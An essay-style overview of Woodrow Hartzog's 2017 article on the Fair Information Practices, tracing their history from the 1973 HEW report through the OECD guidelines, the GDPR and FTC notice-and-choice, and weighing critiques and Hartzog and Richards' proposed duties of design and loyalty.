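# Woodrow Hartzog's "The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices"

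## The Fair Information Practices before 2017

"The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices" is a 2017 article in the *Maryland Law Review* by Woodrow Hartzog, an American scholar of privacy and technology law. It discusses the Fair Information Practices (FIPs), the principles for handling personal data on which most of the world's data protection laws are based. Hartzog argues that the FIPs are indispensable but cannot by themselves govern modern data technologies.

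There is no single official list of the FIPs. Some writers call them Fair Information Practice Principles, or FIPPs, and versions range from four principles to eleven. A critic of the short list may not object to the long one, so it helps to know where each came from.

### Computerised records and the 1973 report

By the early 1970s, American agencies and companies were moving their files on people from paper to computers. Elliot Richardson, head of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee to study what harm this might cause. HEW published the committee's findings in 1973 as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The members wrote that probably most of them had started without much sense of urgency, but testimony from more than 100 witnesses changed their minds.

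The committee traced the danger to three effects of computers. An organisation could process far more data than before, and could easily move it between departments and to outsiders. It also handed its records to technicians who often had little contact with the people the records described or with the officials who relied on them.

One of the committee's examples was the National Driver Register, a federal file of people whose driving licences a state had denied or withdrawn. Before the register existed, states tended to ask each other only about suspicious applicants. The register made searching easy, and most states began checking every applicant. The searches produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff cut by hand to about 500 probable ones, and roughly a quarter of those were wrong. So some 125 people a day might have to show that they had never lost a licence, and at least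 one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. This harm came from routine searching, without any theft or leak of data.

Scholars at the time mostly defined privacy as a person's control over who gets information about them. The committee found this one-sided. A bank and its borrower, for example, both need the loan record, so neither should decide alone what it contains and how it is used. The committee instead proposed "mutuality", a right for the individual to take part in those decisions, and then set out five principles.

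1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records in secret.
2. People must be able to learn what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
5. Organisations that hold or use personal records must make sure the data are reliable enough for the intended use, and must guard against misuse.

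The committee wanted Congress to write these into a code for all public and private automated systems that hold personal data, with criminal penalties and a right to sue for damages. It rejected a central regulator as too complicated and costly. It also conceded that its idea of privacy gave no basis for deciding in advance which data an organisation may record.

That concession introduces a distinction between procedural and substantive rules that is central to much of the later dispute. A procedural rule sets the steps an organisation must take before or while doing something, such as disclosing, asking consent or keeping records. A substantive rule governs what an organisation may do at all, whatever it has disclosed and whatever people have agreed to. A rule that a lender must warn customers before selling their files is procedural, while a ban on selling them is substantive. Most of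 the five principles are procedural, but the fifth is substantive and the third is mixed, because it limits use unless people consent.

### The eight OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, took up the subject because its members were passing inconsistent privacy laws. Governments feared that the differences would block data at borders and disrupt banking and insurance. The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) therefore aimed both to protect privacy and to keep data moving. Its eight principles became the standard list. The right-hand column below applies each to a lender that keeps a file on a customer who wants a car loan.

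| Principle | What it demands | The lender's file |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Limits on what an organisation gathers, and fair and lawful methods, with the person's knowledge or consent where appropriate | The lender asks about income and debts, not religion, and does not secretly record calls |
| Data quality | Data that are relevant to the purpose and, as far as it requires, accurate, complete and current | When the customer pays off an old debt, the file shows it |
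| Purpose specification | A stated purpose, at the latest when collection happens | The lender explains that it wants the figures to judge the application |
| Use limitation | No other use or disclosure without consent or legal authority | The lender does not pass the income figure to a car dealer for marketing unless the customer agrees |
| Security safeguards | Reasonable protection against loss, intrusion and tampering | Only staff who handle loans can open the file |
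| Openness | A general policy of openness about data practices | Anyone can find out that the lender keeps such files, why, and who is responsible |
| Individual participation | A right to see one's data, to get reasons for a refusal, and to challenge errors | The customer disputes a missed payment that never happened and gets the entry erased |
| Accountability | A responsible party that answers for compliance | The lender answers for the file even if a contractor stores it |

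The experts who drafted the list could not agree on any kind of data that every country regards as sensitive, so the first principle calls for limits on collection without specifying any. They were more confident about individual participation, and described the right to see and challenge one's data as perhaps the most important safeguard.

In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, Fred Cate (2006), a law professor at Indiana University, sorted the eight principles by how far a person's consent can change them. He noted that data quality and security seem non-negotiable, since consent doesn't excuse inaccurate or unprotected data. Consent can override the use limitation principle. Openness and individual participation are meant to keep people informed and involved.

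The OECD saw no need to rethink the core principles when it revised its guidelines in 2013, and it reaffirmed them in 2021. It has never offered them as a complete law of privacy. They remain in its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) as non-binding minimum standards, which countries may supplement.

### From principles to law

The United States was the first to legislate on the HEW model. Congress passed the Privacy Act a year after the HEW committee's report came out, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* ranks the report among the more significant influences on the law. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer enthusiasts, explained the new rules in plain language. An agency that asks for personal information must state its legal authority, whether the person has to answer, and how it will use the reply. People may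 inspect and copy their records and have errors corrected.

The Act fell short of the committee's plan, though, because it bound federal agencies but not private companies. It was also weaker than the bill described in *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, which would have created a Privacy Commission to examine agencies' proposals for new data banks. Congress settled for a commission to study the subject. As Cate recounts, that commission, which reported in 1977, mostly preferred to inform people and let them weigh the trade-off themselves, but it did want to forbid the collection of a few types of information, such as arrest records in employment.

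The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 went further, requiring every member state to pass a law covering companies as well as governments. Besides including the familiar principles, it restricted the transfer of data to countries with weak protection, gave extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health and religion, and let people learn the logic behind certain automated decisions. Independent authorities supervised compliance. Cate called the directive the "high-water mark" of substantive protection, but he also pointed out how often it allowed data to be used with consent. Consent came first on its list of grounds for processing data, and explicit consent could lift the restriction on sensitive data.

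The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive. The EU adopted it in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018, so Hartzog wrote in the gap between the two dates. Article 5 restates the FIPs under seven headings:

- lawfulness, fairness and transparency
- purpose limitation
- data minimisation, which means holding no more than the purpose needs
- accuracy
- storage limitation
- security
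- accountability

Article 6 then requires any processing to have at least one of six lawful grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party. The last ground applies only where the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh those interests. A European lender can therefore record repayments without asking for consent, because the loan contract requires it.

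The Article 5 principles apply whichever ground a company relies on, so a lender must still comply with data minimisation and accuracy after a customer clicks "agree". The rest of the regulation gives people rights of access, correction, erasure and objection, and requires companies to keep records, report breaches and assess risky projects in advance. National authorities can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many of these duties are procedural, but the regulation's core requirements are substantive.

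### The Federal Trade Commission's shorter list

American companies outside a few regulated industries faced nothing like this. Their main overseer was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that could act against "unfair" and "deceptive" business practices. In the mid-1990s it began urging commercial websites to post privacy policies. Posting one was voluntary, but the FTC treated a site that broke its own policy as having deceived its customers.

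In *Fair Information Practice Principles*, a part of its 1998 report to Congress, the FTC listed five principles that it considered common to the American, Canadian and European codes. Notice meant telling people about data practices before collecting anything. Choice meant giving them options about uses beyond the transaction itself. Access meant letting them see and contest their data, security meant keeping data accurate and protected, and enforcement meant having a way to make companies follow the other four principles. The FTC called notice the most fundamental, reasoning that choice, access and enforcement mean little to a person who does not know a company's data practices. It also expected notice and choice to be easy online, where a company could post a page and a visitor could click a box. A second report, in 2000, dropped enforcement from the list.

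The FTC's shorter list left out the OECD's limits on collection and its rule that later uses must fit the original purpose. As Cate read the list, a company could collect whatever it wanted as long as its notice was accurate. He also said the list dropped data quality, which goes too far, because the FTC's fourth principle includes accuracy. But he was right on his main point, that the list was overwhelmingly procedural apart from security.

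The FTC's legal powers help to explain this. To pursue deception, the agency needs a statement that turned out to be false, and a privacy policy supplies one. The FTC could have relied more on its power over unfair practices, as its staff did in a 1997 letter about children's websites. But the staff still treated notice and consent as the remedy. They thought it likely to be unfair for a site to collect a child's name and address and sell them without telling the parents and getting their prior consent.

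In practice the list shrank again, to notice and choice, under which a company discloses what it does with data and a person's agreement makes it acceptable. Reidenberg (2015) described this as the FTC and the White House's preferred mechanism for online privacy over the previous fifteen years, and found that even the best-drafted notice cannot address some wrongful practices. Hartzog has since told a Senate committee that the approach "passes the risk of online interaction from data collectors onto people".

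### Cate's case that the principles had failed

Cate had made much of the case against notice and choice a decade before Hartzog's article. He thought lawmakers had replaced the goal of protecting people with the goal of giving them control, and had achieved neither.

His best evidence is how consumers responded to notices required by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Act made financial institutions send customers a yearly privacy notice and let them opt out of some transfers of their data to other companies. By July 2001 the institutions had mailed around two billion notices, at an estimated cost of 2 to 5 billion dollars. By mid-August fewer than 5 per cent of consumers had opted out. In a September survey, 35 per cent of respondents could not recall receiving a notice, although the average American had received a dozen or more. The low opt-out rate might mean that people were content,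 that they never read the notices, or that they could not follow them, but in any of these cases the notices did little to protect anyone.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Cate cited figures on unopened junk mail and marketing e-mail, which show little about how people treat a notice from their own bank. He also relied on a trial in which the telephone company U.S. West called customers to ask permission to use their calling records for marketing. The company needed an average of 4.8 attempts to reach someone who could agree, and 28 per cent of customers hung up before hearing the request. But 72 per cent of customers who had called the company themselves agreed. Cate took this to mean that many of the people the company missed would have welcomed the offers. It could equally mean that people's answers depend on when and how a company asks, which is a more serious problem for consent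 than the cost of calling them.

Cate made two further arguments that do not depend on how many people read notices. First, he argued that people have no real choice when a company requires their consent as a condition of service. A bank that prints a consent clause above the signature line on its account form will get agreement from every customer. Second, he argued that some useful systems cannot depend on consent. If borrowers could keep bad debts out of their credit reports, lenders would have no reason to consult the reports.

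He extended the charge to Europe less convincingly. He showed that the directive's text gave consent a prominent place, but he also repeated the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's observation that Europeans were rarely if ever asked for explicit permission. If so, European data protection can hardly have relied on consent in practice.

*This Is Going Better Than I Expected* (2007), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, expressed impatience similar to Cate's, complaining that the FIPs "produce a lot of churn" and neither protect privacy nor prevent harm to consumers.

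Cate proposed replacing the FIPs, as regulators applied them, with a set of Consumer Privacy Protection Principles, the first of which was preventing harm. The law would ban uses of data that are always harmful, such as fraud, and would not regulate uses that are not reasonably likely to cause harm. It would focus on the use of data and largely ignore its collection. Companies would pay for foreseeable damage they caused negligently or intentionally. Cate modeled his proposal on ordinary consumer law, under which a seller cannot escape a fraud claim by giving notice of the fraud.

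The weak point in Cate's proposal is his definition of harm as "damage to persons or property". A company that tracks people's reading habits, or works out from their purchases that they are ill, may damage neither. For uses that people reasonably find intrusive or offensive, Cate would let governments require consent if it was likely to work. He therefore relied on consent to address the injuries most particular to privacy, even though he had spent the chapter criticising it.

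He also judged the FIPs "as applied today" to have failed, and he wrote of reclaiming their original, broader form. A reader who admires the OECD's full list could accept nearly all of his evidence and conclude that governments should start enforcing the other principles. Hartzog addresses that reader too, because he doubts that even the full list is enough.

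## The article's argument, 2017

Hartzog has restated the article's argument in two shorter texts. One is an essay about people's control over their personal information in the online magazine IAI News, which he presents as an adaptation of the article. The other is his 2019 testimony to a Senate committee, *Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States*, in which he explained what he values in the FIPs and what he thinks they miss. He adapted the testimony partly from the article and partly from his other work.

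### Why he calls the principles invaluable

Hartzog told the senators that countries need a common set of values because personal data cross borders so quickly, and that the FIPs provide one. In *Fair Information Practices*, Gellman (2025) dates the international agreement on them to the late 1970s and finds that it has lasted. But the agreement is looser than this suggests, because the name covers lists as different as the OECD's and the FTC's.

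The FIPs are also more precise than the word "privacy". In *What is Privacy?*, Hartzog describes asking his students each year to define the term. Some say it means control over personal information, others secrecy or the right to be left alone, and every answer seems right but incomplete. A regulator using the FIPs can skip that debate and ask a company what data it holds and why.

This precision makes the FIPs a benchmark for technologies that came after them. In *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016) applied them to commercial therapeutic robots for home use. They also drew on research ethics, so even sympathetic users of the FIPs have wanted to supplement them.

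### What the principles miss

Hartzog testified that the FIPs had also "painted lawmakers into a corner". They worked fairly well for the first wave of personal computing, when the main concern was institutions gathering records about people in databases. He listed several newer problems that generally fall outside their scope.

People on social media can hurt each other. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a drunk friend, and the friend's employer sees it. The friend could lose their job even if the platform stored the picture securely, published its data practices and removed the picture on request.

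Companies can also manipulate people into revealing information. Hartzog's examples include apps that encourage users to keep a daily "streak" going and platforms that prompt them to share old posts. Robots that look and act human raise a similar problem, because people respond to them as if they were human. If a child confides in a talking doll, the FIPs govern what the manufacturer does with the recording, but they barely address the design of a doll that encourages children to confide in it.

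A company may treat people worse because it predicts they will do or suffer something, and they can't correct a prediction the way a borrower can correct a false record of a missed payment. Information about a person can also come from someone else. Hartzog pointed out that when his relatives send their DNA to a testing company, they reveal part of his, whether or not he consents.

He also criticised data protection law for focusing on individuals. Privacy abuses fall more heavily on marginalised communities, particularly communities of color, and a law designed around individuals' data can fail to account for this.

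Some of these gaps are wider than others. The OECD's first principle requires fair methods of collection, which arguably rules out tricking people into handing over data. The EU's 1995 directive let people learn the logic behind certain automated decisions, so European law already regulated predictions to some extent. The photograph and the doll support Hartzog's argument better, because the harm in them does not depend on how anyone keeps records.

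He thought newer technology was straining the older principles too, among them data minimisation, transparency and access. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, gives one reason. Companies often discover what data are worth only after collecting them, so requiring them to state their purposes in advance could hamper innovation. A supporter of the OECD list would answer that the requirement exists to prevent those unplanned uses.

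### Three faults of control

Hartzog's essay opens by describing the popularity of control as an approach to privacy. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that people want control over what they share more than they want complete privacy, and Microsoft and Google also promised users control. The FTC adopted the idea as well, and it underlies older scholarly definitions of privacy, including Alan Westin's.

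Hartzog calls control over personal information essential to autonomy and dignity, but he thinks companies and governments treat it as if people had unlimited attention to give it.

One fault is that the company chooses the options, a point he developed in the testimony. He compared this to letting his children choose between the park and the movies so that they would feel they had decided and not ask to visit the pet store. Companies can also make the button they prefer bright and the other one grey, or shame people for declining. Legally requiring protective default settings helps less than one might expect, because an app can keep asking until the user gives in.

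A second fault is that control does not scale. A person may be able to manage one company's settings, but most people deal with dozens of companies, and each asks for decisions. Hartzog argued that merging them all into one firm wouldn't solve this, because the risks would be hard to see in any policy, whether it was short and general or long and detailed.

Giving people control also shifts risk onto them, even though companies are better placed to foresee the danger. Once a company has offered a setting, it can treat a person's failure to use that setting as agreement. Someone who remembers to adjust Facebook may forget the smart television or the robot vacuum cleaner, and so appear to have accepted whatever the companies behind those devices do.

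### How much reading and clicking?

Hartzog argues that control does not scale. He writes that an ordinary user would need 76 working days to quickly read every privacy policy they encounter in a year, a figure he took from a 2012 article in *The Atlantic*. His footnote also cites the 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor.

The study's own estimate is much lower. Hintze (2017) reports it in *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* as 244 hours a year for 1,462 websites. The three versions below assume an eight-hour working day.

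| Figure | Hours a year | Working days | Minutes per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Cranor's estimate | 244 | 30.5 | 10 |
| Hartzog's figure | 608 | 76 | 25 |
| Twenty important sites only | 3.3 | 0.4 | 10 |

Hartzog's number is therefore about two and a half times the study's figure. His point still holds at the lower figure, since hardly anyone will spend six working weeks a year on privacy policies.

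The last row addresses Hintze's doubt that people need to read every policy. Someone who just browses most sites may reasonably care only about the few that hold their credit card number or address book. Reading the policies of twenty such sites (an invented number) takes a little over three hours.

But a site's own policy may not cover every company that tracks its visitors. Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework*, cite a 2009 count of 14 advertising services that tracked visitors to the *New York Times* website. The newspaper's policy did not cover them. At ten minutes each, reading the newspaper's policy and the 14 others would take two and a half hours. Companies also revise their policies, so one reading isn't enough. Hintze's objection works against the annual total, but much less well against the claim that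 people cannot follow where their data go.

Hartzog's other figures come from a 2015 Pew Research Center study of apps in Google's store. Apps could seek 235 types of permission, and the average app asked for about five. The average is more informative, because the 235 types were counted across the whole store. At an average of five each, 80 apps on a phone would ask for 400 permissions.

Deciding on 400 permissions is a lot of work, but it is not obviously impossible. At 15 seconds each, they would take an hour and 40 minutes, and a simple rule, such as refusing location data to everything except maps, could save effort. Hartzog doubts that people can be consistent across so many settings, though the essay offers no evidence on this. His point that settings change and people have to start again is stronger. A permission also reveals little about what the company will do with the data, which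 is usually what a person would need to know.

### Does the argument reach the full list?

Most of Hartzog's case against control applies to notice and choice, not to the principles that do not depend on consent, such as data quality and security. The scaling problem also affects one other principle, individual participation. Someone with 80 apps who wanted to check their data in each one might have to contact 80 companies.

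Hartzog told the senators that the push for consent and control came partly from the FIPs themselves. Susser goes further and writes that the HEW committee designed its principles to strengthen individual control, but the committee had proposed mutuality instead. Those who later reduced the FIPs to notice and choice are more to blame for the push than the original list is.

The omissions are a better argument against the full list, because a company could satisfy all eight OECD principles and still sell the talking doll. Hintze unintentionally supplies another argument. A committee of the European Parliament had proposed icons to show, for example, that a company collected no more data than necessary. Hintze asked whether "necessary" would allow extra data that made a service work better. He also warned that an icon showing that a company used data only for its original purposes would encourage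 companies to define those purposes very broadly.

He was criticising the icons, but the rules behind them have the same weakness. If a company may describe its purpose as "improving our services", purpose limitation and data minimisation restrict it very little. Much depends on whether regulators reject such descriptions. This supports Hartzog's conclusion that the full list is not enough, but it also suggests that stricter enforcement could achieve a good deal before lawmakers add anything new.

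Hartzog is less convincing on Europe. He overstates the legal role of consent when he calls it the "centerpiece" of the entire GDPR. Susser likewise thinks the regulation keeps the earlier emphasis on informed consent. Yet consent is only one of the six lawful grounds for processing data, and it does not override the Article 5 principles. Hartzog himself later urged Congress to take purpose limits seriously and to require companies to have a "legitimate interest" in processing data. Both ideas are in the GDPR. Consent is still prominent in the regulation, and Hartzog fairly points out that companies use it to justify many practices.

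### Is notice still worth having?

By 2018, many American privacy scholars were dissatisfied with notice and choice. Blanke, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues (2018), a group that included Hartzog, told a federal agency that it was largely ineffective. Scholars still disagreed about how much of it to keep.

Reidenberg and colleagues examined federal class actions about online privacy from February 1999 to November 2013, alongside the FTC's cases from the same period. The class actions included 165 lawsuits about roughly 89 separate events. The researchers sorted the complaints into four kinds of wrong and asked which ones a good notice could have prevented.

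| Wrong | Could a good notice prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosure | Yes, if it says who will receive the data and why, but not if the company breaks its promise |
| Secret collection | Yes, if it describes every method and type of data |
| Poor security | No |
| Keeping data too long | Partly, because the public expects limits that a notice cannot waive |

Even the two favourable answers apply only if society does not regard the practice as unfair in itself. Some companies that rented out computers secretly recorded what customers typed and switched on their webcams. Under the study's scheme this is secret collection, so disclosure would remove the secrecy. But few people would think it acceptable for a company to watch its customers at home just because the rental agreement mentioned the camera.

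Poor security shows the limits of notice most clearly, because no wording in a privacy policy would have kept hackers out. Only 17 of the events, about a fifth, involved poor security, but they led to more than 96 lawsuits, 49 of them over a single breach at Sony.

The study offers weaker support for going beyond the FIPs. Security is already one of the OECD's principles, and the GDPR limits how long companies may store data, so the full list of FIPs covers both of the wrongs that notice handles worst. The method also misses a good deal because, as the researchers acknowledge, people do not sue over practices they never discover, and American law gave them few ways to sue over online privacy. However, some of the FTC's cases are early evidence for Hartzog's concern with design, because they involved misleading interfaces and default settings, which the study counted as secret collection.

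Hintze, who had been Microsoft's chief privacy counsel, defended long privacy statements in the same volume of the *Maryland Law Review* as Hartzog's article. He accepted that consumers rarely read them but denied that length was the reason, since most never click the link and so don't know how long the statement is. Regulators, journalists and campaigners do read them, and can punish or embarrass a company on everyone's behalf. He compared the statements to public companies' long financial reports, which few small investors read but professionals study closely.

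He also argued that writing a detailed statement forces a company to find out what it does with data, and that people sometimes need a full account later. A woman planning to leave an abusive husband, for instance, may suddenly need to know which apps reveal her location.

Hintze gives examples of outside scrutiny but doesn't measure how often it changes what companies do. Such scrutiny also works only if the privacy statement is specific, and Reidenberg and colleagues note that companies have reasons to keep their policies vague. Hintze's argument conflicts little with Hartzog's, because Hintze defends the privacy statement as a public record and sets aside the merits of notice and consent as beyond the scope of his essay.

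Susser's argument centred on separating notice from consent. He agreed that consent mostly fails to protect people, but thought critics had wrongly assumed that notice matters only as preparation for consent. He argued that people need more information about data systems as those systems become more complicated. He also thought it unwise to give up an existing tool when Congress was unlikely to pass stronger rules.

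That political argument can also count against relying on notice. Reidenberg and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who observed that industry resists disclosure rules less than direct limits on its conduct, so regulators who lack political support may settle for disclosure. Lawmakers who keep notice because it is achievable may never get to the harder rules. Notice is safest when treated as Hintze and Susser describe it, as a source of information that does not by itself make a practice acceptable.

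### What Hartzog would add

The essay ends with a short proposal that the law should save control for the situations where it works best and hold companies accountable for the rest. Hartzog does not say there which decisions people should keep, although the proposal depends on the answer.

He was more specific in the testimony. He wanted duties based on the trust people place in companies, including a duty of loyalty, and limits on how companies design their products. People could not waive these protections by clicking "I agree". He also wanted outright limits on data, which might include mandatory deletion or a ban on collecting certain kinds, such as biometric and genetic data. He would not rule out a moratorium on technologies that gravely threaten civil liberties. Regulators could make rules and impose substantial penalties, and individuals could sue.

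A ban on collecting genetic data would solve the problem Hartzog raises about relatives' DNA tests, because it would bind the testing company regardless of what the relatives had agreed to. It would also stop relatives who understood the risks and still wanted the test.

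## Duties of design and loyalty, 2016 to 2022

Hartzog drew the proposals he took to the Senate from two projects. In his book *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018), he argued for design rules, which are legal limits on how companies may build hardware, software and interfaces. In a series of papers, he and Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote about relational duties, which a company owes people because they have trusted it and are exposed to it.

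### Why design needs its own rules

Hartzog's point that companies choose people's options is part of the book's broader argument that design is a form of power over users. In his *Book review* for a privacy trade association, Barszcz quotes Hartzog's slogan, "Design is everywhere; design is power and design is political."

When fellow privacy scholar Solove (2018) interviewed him about the book, Hartzog used the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example. An app had collected data on more than 50 million Facebook users, including friends of the people who had signed up to it. Facebook maintained that everyone involved had consented. Hartzog pointed out that the friends' consent was hidden where few people would find it and was too vague to mean much. Facebook had designed both the feature that let the app collect the data and the setting that counted as permission.

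Hartzog thinks privacy law around the world mostly gives companies three instructions: do not lie, do not harm, and follow the FIPs. A company can obey the first by telling the truth in a contract nobody reads, while its screens lead users to believe something else. The second covers little, because courts usually look for a concrete injury such as a financial loss, and the damage from design tends to be gradual and spread over many people. The FIPs were a response to databases, and a company can manage a database impeccably even if it used a manipulative interface to fill it.

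This overstates the gap in Europe, where the GDPR requires companies to build in data protection "by design and by default". But the legal scholar Julie Cohen observes in *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (Knight Institute, 2021) that the regulation does not specify which design practices it requires. Regulators therefore often fall back on accusing companies of faulty disclosure.

### Soft, moderate and robust responses

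Hartzog wanted the law to promote trust, obscurity and autonomy. People walking through a city have obscurity, the least familiar of these values, because strangers can see them but are unlikely to identify them. They behave accordingly, but facial recognition can remove that obscurity. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner says in *A design blueprint for privacy* that obscurity protects people when there is no one to trust.

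According to Leonardo's *Review of Privacy's Blueprint* (2018), Hartzog borrowed from product safety and consumer protection law to propose standards against deceptive, abusive and dangerous design. Abusive design exploits people's limited understanding or willpower, even without a falsehood, as when an app asks for permission to send notifications almost every time it opens.

The strength of the legal response would depend on the problem. A soft response might be public money for education or help with setting technical standards. In a moderate one, courts would treat design as a kind of promise. If an app shows a padlock beside a message, a judge could hold the company to the security that the padlock implies, regardless of its terms of use. Hartzog reserved robust responses, such as heavy regulation, for the worst problems. His examples were spyware and, possibly, the careless connection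 of household objects to the internet.

The book also proposes a "privacy box" for social media, which Barszcz describes. Viewers would have to accept stricter confidentiality terms before seeing what was in the box. This would help with the photograph of the drunk friend, since an employer who opened the box would have agreed to keep the contents confidential. But the person posting the picture would have to choose to use the box, and the friend might get no say.

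Solove asked Hartzog about the common objection that regulators understand technology too poorly to tell engineers how to build things. Hartzog agreed that lawmakers had made mistakes in regulating design and thought they should leave some designs alone, such as encryption, which governments have wanted companies to weaken with "backdoors". But he noted the law already sets safety requirements for cars, planes and buildings, and agencies can hire technologists and psychologists. He also argued that lawmakers who ignore design are in effect approving whatever companies do with it.

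The comparison with cars only partly answers the objection. Engineers can crash a car and measure what happens to the dummy, but no comparable test shows when an interface stops persuading people and starts abusing them. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers some wording for that line. It let a federal bureau forbid financial companies from taking "unreasonable advantage" of a customer's lack of understanding or inability to protect their own interests. Hartzog generally prefers flexible standards like this to detailed technical rules, which regulators are more likely to get wrong.

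### The four duties of trust

Design rules can apply whether or not a product's users trust its maker, but relational duties depend on trust. In *Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law* (2016), Richards and Hartzog proposed reinterpreting the existing principles in terms of trust, to make them substantive instead of procedural, and adding a new principle of loyalty.

Richards and Hartzog (2017) developed the idea in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation*, which encourages people to confuse trackers with misleading data. One technique is software that hides a person's real searches among hundreds of fake ones. Richards and Hartzog accepted that obfuscation could help people who have no better option. But they objected that it leaves individuals to defend themselves against far more powerful organisations, and that people still have to trust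 whoever designs the software. They preferred to use the law to make companies trustworthy, and set out four duties for that purpose.

Hartzog (2019) defined each duty in his written Senate testimony, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. The table lists each definition beside the closest OECD principle.

| Duty | Nearest FIP | What the duty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Openness | The company must make itself understood and volunteer what matters most to people's well-being, even if this puts them off |
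| Discretion | Use limitation | The company treats data as confidential from the start and does not disclose them against people's interests or expectations |
| Protection | Security safeguards | Little: the company does everything within reason to keep out hackers and other outsiders |
| Loyalty | None | The company puts people's interests ahead of its own short-term gain and does not exploit their limited resources or understanding |

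If a fitness app sells its users' heart data to insurers, notice and choice might require only a sentence in the privacy policy and a click. A duty of honesty would require a plain warning before anyone signed up. A duty of discretion would forbid the sale if it went against the users' interests, even after a warning. If the app instead sells no data, but works out when its users feel worst about their bodies and advertises its premium plan at those moments, only a duty of loyalty clearly applies, because no data have leaked and the company has told no lies.

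Honesty still depends on people's attention, so it has some of the same weakness as notice. Someone with 80 apps could receive 80 warnings, even if each was plainly written. Richards and Hartzog answer that even poor notices can make people sceptical enough to avoid misplacing their trust, but that is a modest benefit.

### From the testimony to "GDPR-lite"

In his 2019 testimony, Hartzog still wanted Congress to keep the FIPs and add non-waivable duties and outright limits on data. He said duties of trust alone would not be enough because some practices harm society without betraying anyone. He also wanted any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, since they had pioneered rules on data breaches and biometric data.

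Hartzog and Richards (2021) were more hostile to the European model. In *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law*, they warned that Congress might adopt a diluted version of the GDPR, which they called "GDPR-lite". They granted that European rules had "undeniable virtues" but argued that the FIPs assume that processing data is always worthwhile, when even fairly processed data can be used to oppress people. They also argued that data protection law ignores what the industry's demand for data does to democracy, the environment and people's attention. They wanted lawmakers to consider taxes, outright bans, stronger claims for breach of confidence, and ways to hold the people behind a company liable.

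They added that consent requirements "ultimately normalize" the collection and surveillance they are supposed to restrain. Hartzog had said something similar in 2019, when he told the senators that more transparency and control had repeatedly made things worse. Congress could keep consent rules that were merely weak and add stronger ones, but keeping rules that teach people to accept surveillance would do harm. Hartzog and Richards offered no evidence of that effect in the 2021 piece, and it would be hard to isolate because people may have got used to data collection simply by using free services.

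There is better evidence that procedural rules can fail inside companies. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, attended industry conferences, and studied webinars and product demonstrations. He concluded that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection.

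Waldman explained this with a theory that Lauren Edelman had developed from employers' responses to discrimination law. A vague rule leaves a company's staff to decide what compliance means, and they tend to interpret it in terms of efficiency and avoiding lawsuits. They write policies and fill in checklists, which judges and regulators then accept as proof that the company obeyed the law. When a rule is clear but procedural, software can produce the paperwork automatically.

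Waldman met many of his interviewees at industry events, so his research can show how this happens but not how common it is. He acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and that some described themselves as "stewards" of data in earlier research. But his separate interviews with engineers suggested that these good intentions do not always reach the people who build the products.

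Cohen made a related case against the privacy bills before Congress in 2019 and 2020, most of which relied on individual rights to control data. She objected that people exercise such rights one at a time and after engineers have designed the system. A person can choose among the options on a screen but cannot change the arrangements between the companies behind it or stop a company from inferring what the person declined to reveal. In Europe, companies have begun sharing consent panels that pass one person's choices to many firms. These panels make compliance easier for the companies, but users still cannot change the terms.

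Cohen also gives a reason to expect an American copy of the GDPR to be weaker. She found that policymakers had largely accepted the industry's claim that innovation depends on freedom to reuse data, so most of the bills did not take purpose limitation seriously. Without purpose limitation, an American law would lack one of the GDPR's main substantive rules.

### How the duty of loyalty would work

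Richards and Hartzog summarised their alternative, a duty of loyalty, for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020). The duty would bar a company from designing technology or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trusted it. They had a full theory by 2022 and offered lawmakers a model in *Legislating Data Loyalty*.

The duty would arise when a company invites people's trust and receives it, when they become vulnerable by exposing themselves to the company, and when it controls their data and what they experience online. Most apps and websites would probably qualify. The strictest version would apply to the companies with the most power over people, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook. Courts could also impose a duty on another company if the facts of a case justified it. The GDPR, by contrast, sets broadly the same rules for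 Facebook and a coffee shop.

In law, loyalty can mean following someone's instructions or acting in their best interests. A lawyer generally has to follow a client's instructions, even unwise ones. The trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy the teenager a sports car and spend the money on education instead. Richards and Hartzog chose the "best interests" meaning because most people online give no clear instructions, and companies can manipulate those they do give. Under this duty, an email service could briefly keep deleted messages in case the user deleted them by mistake, but it could not secretly keep them for its own purposes. A navigation app could not send drivers on a longer route to please an advertiser.

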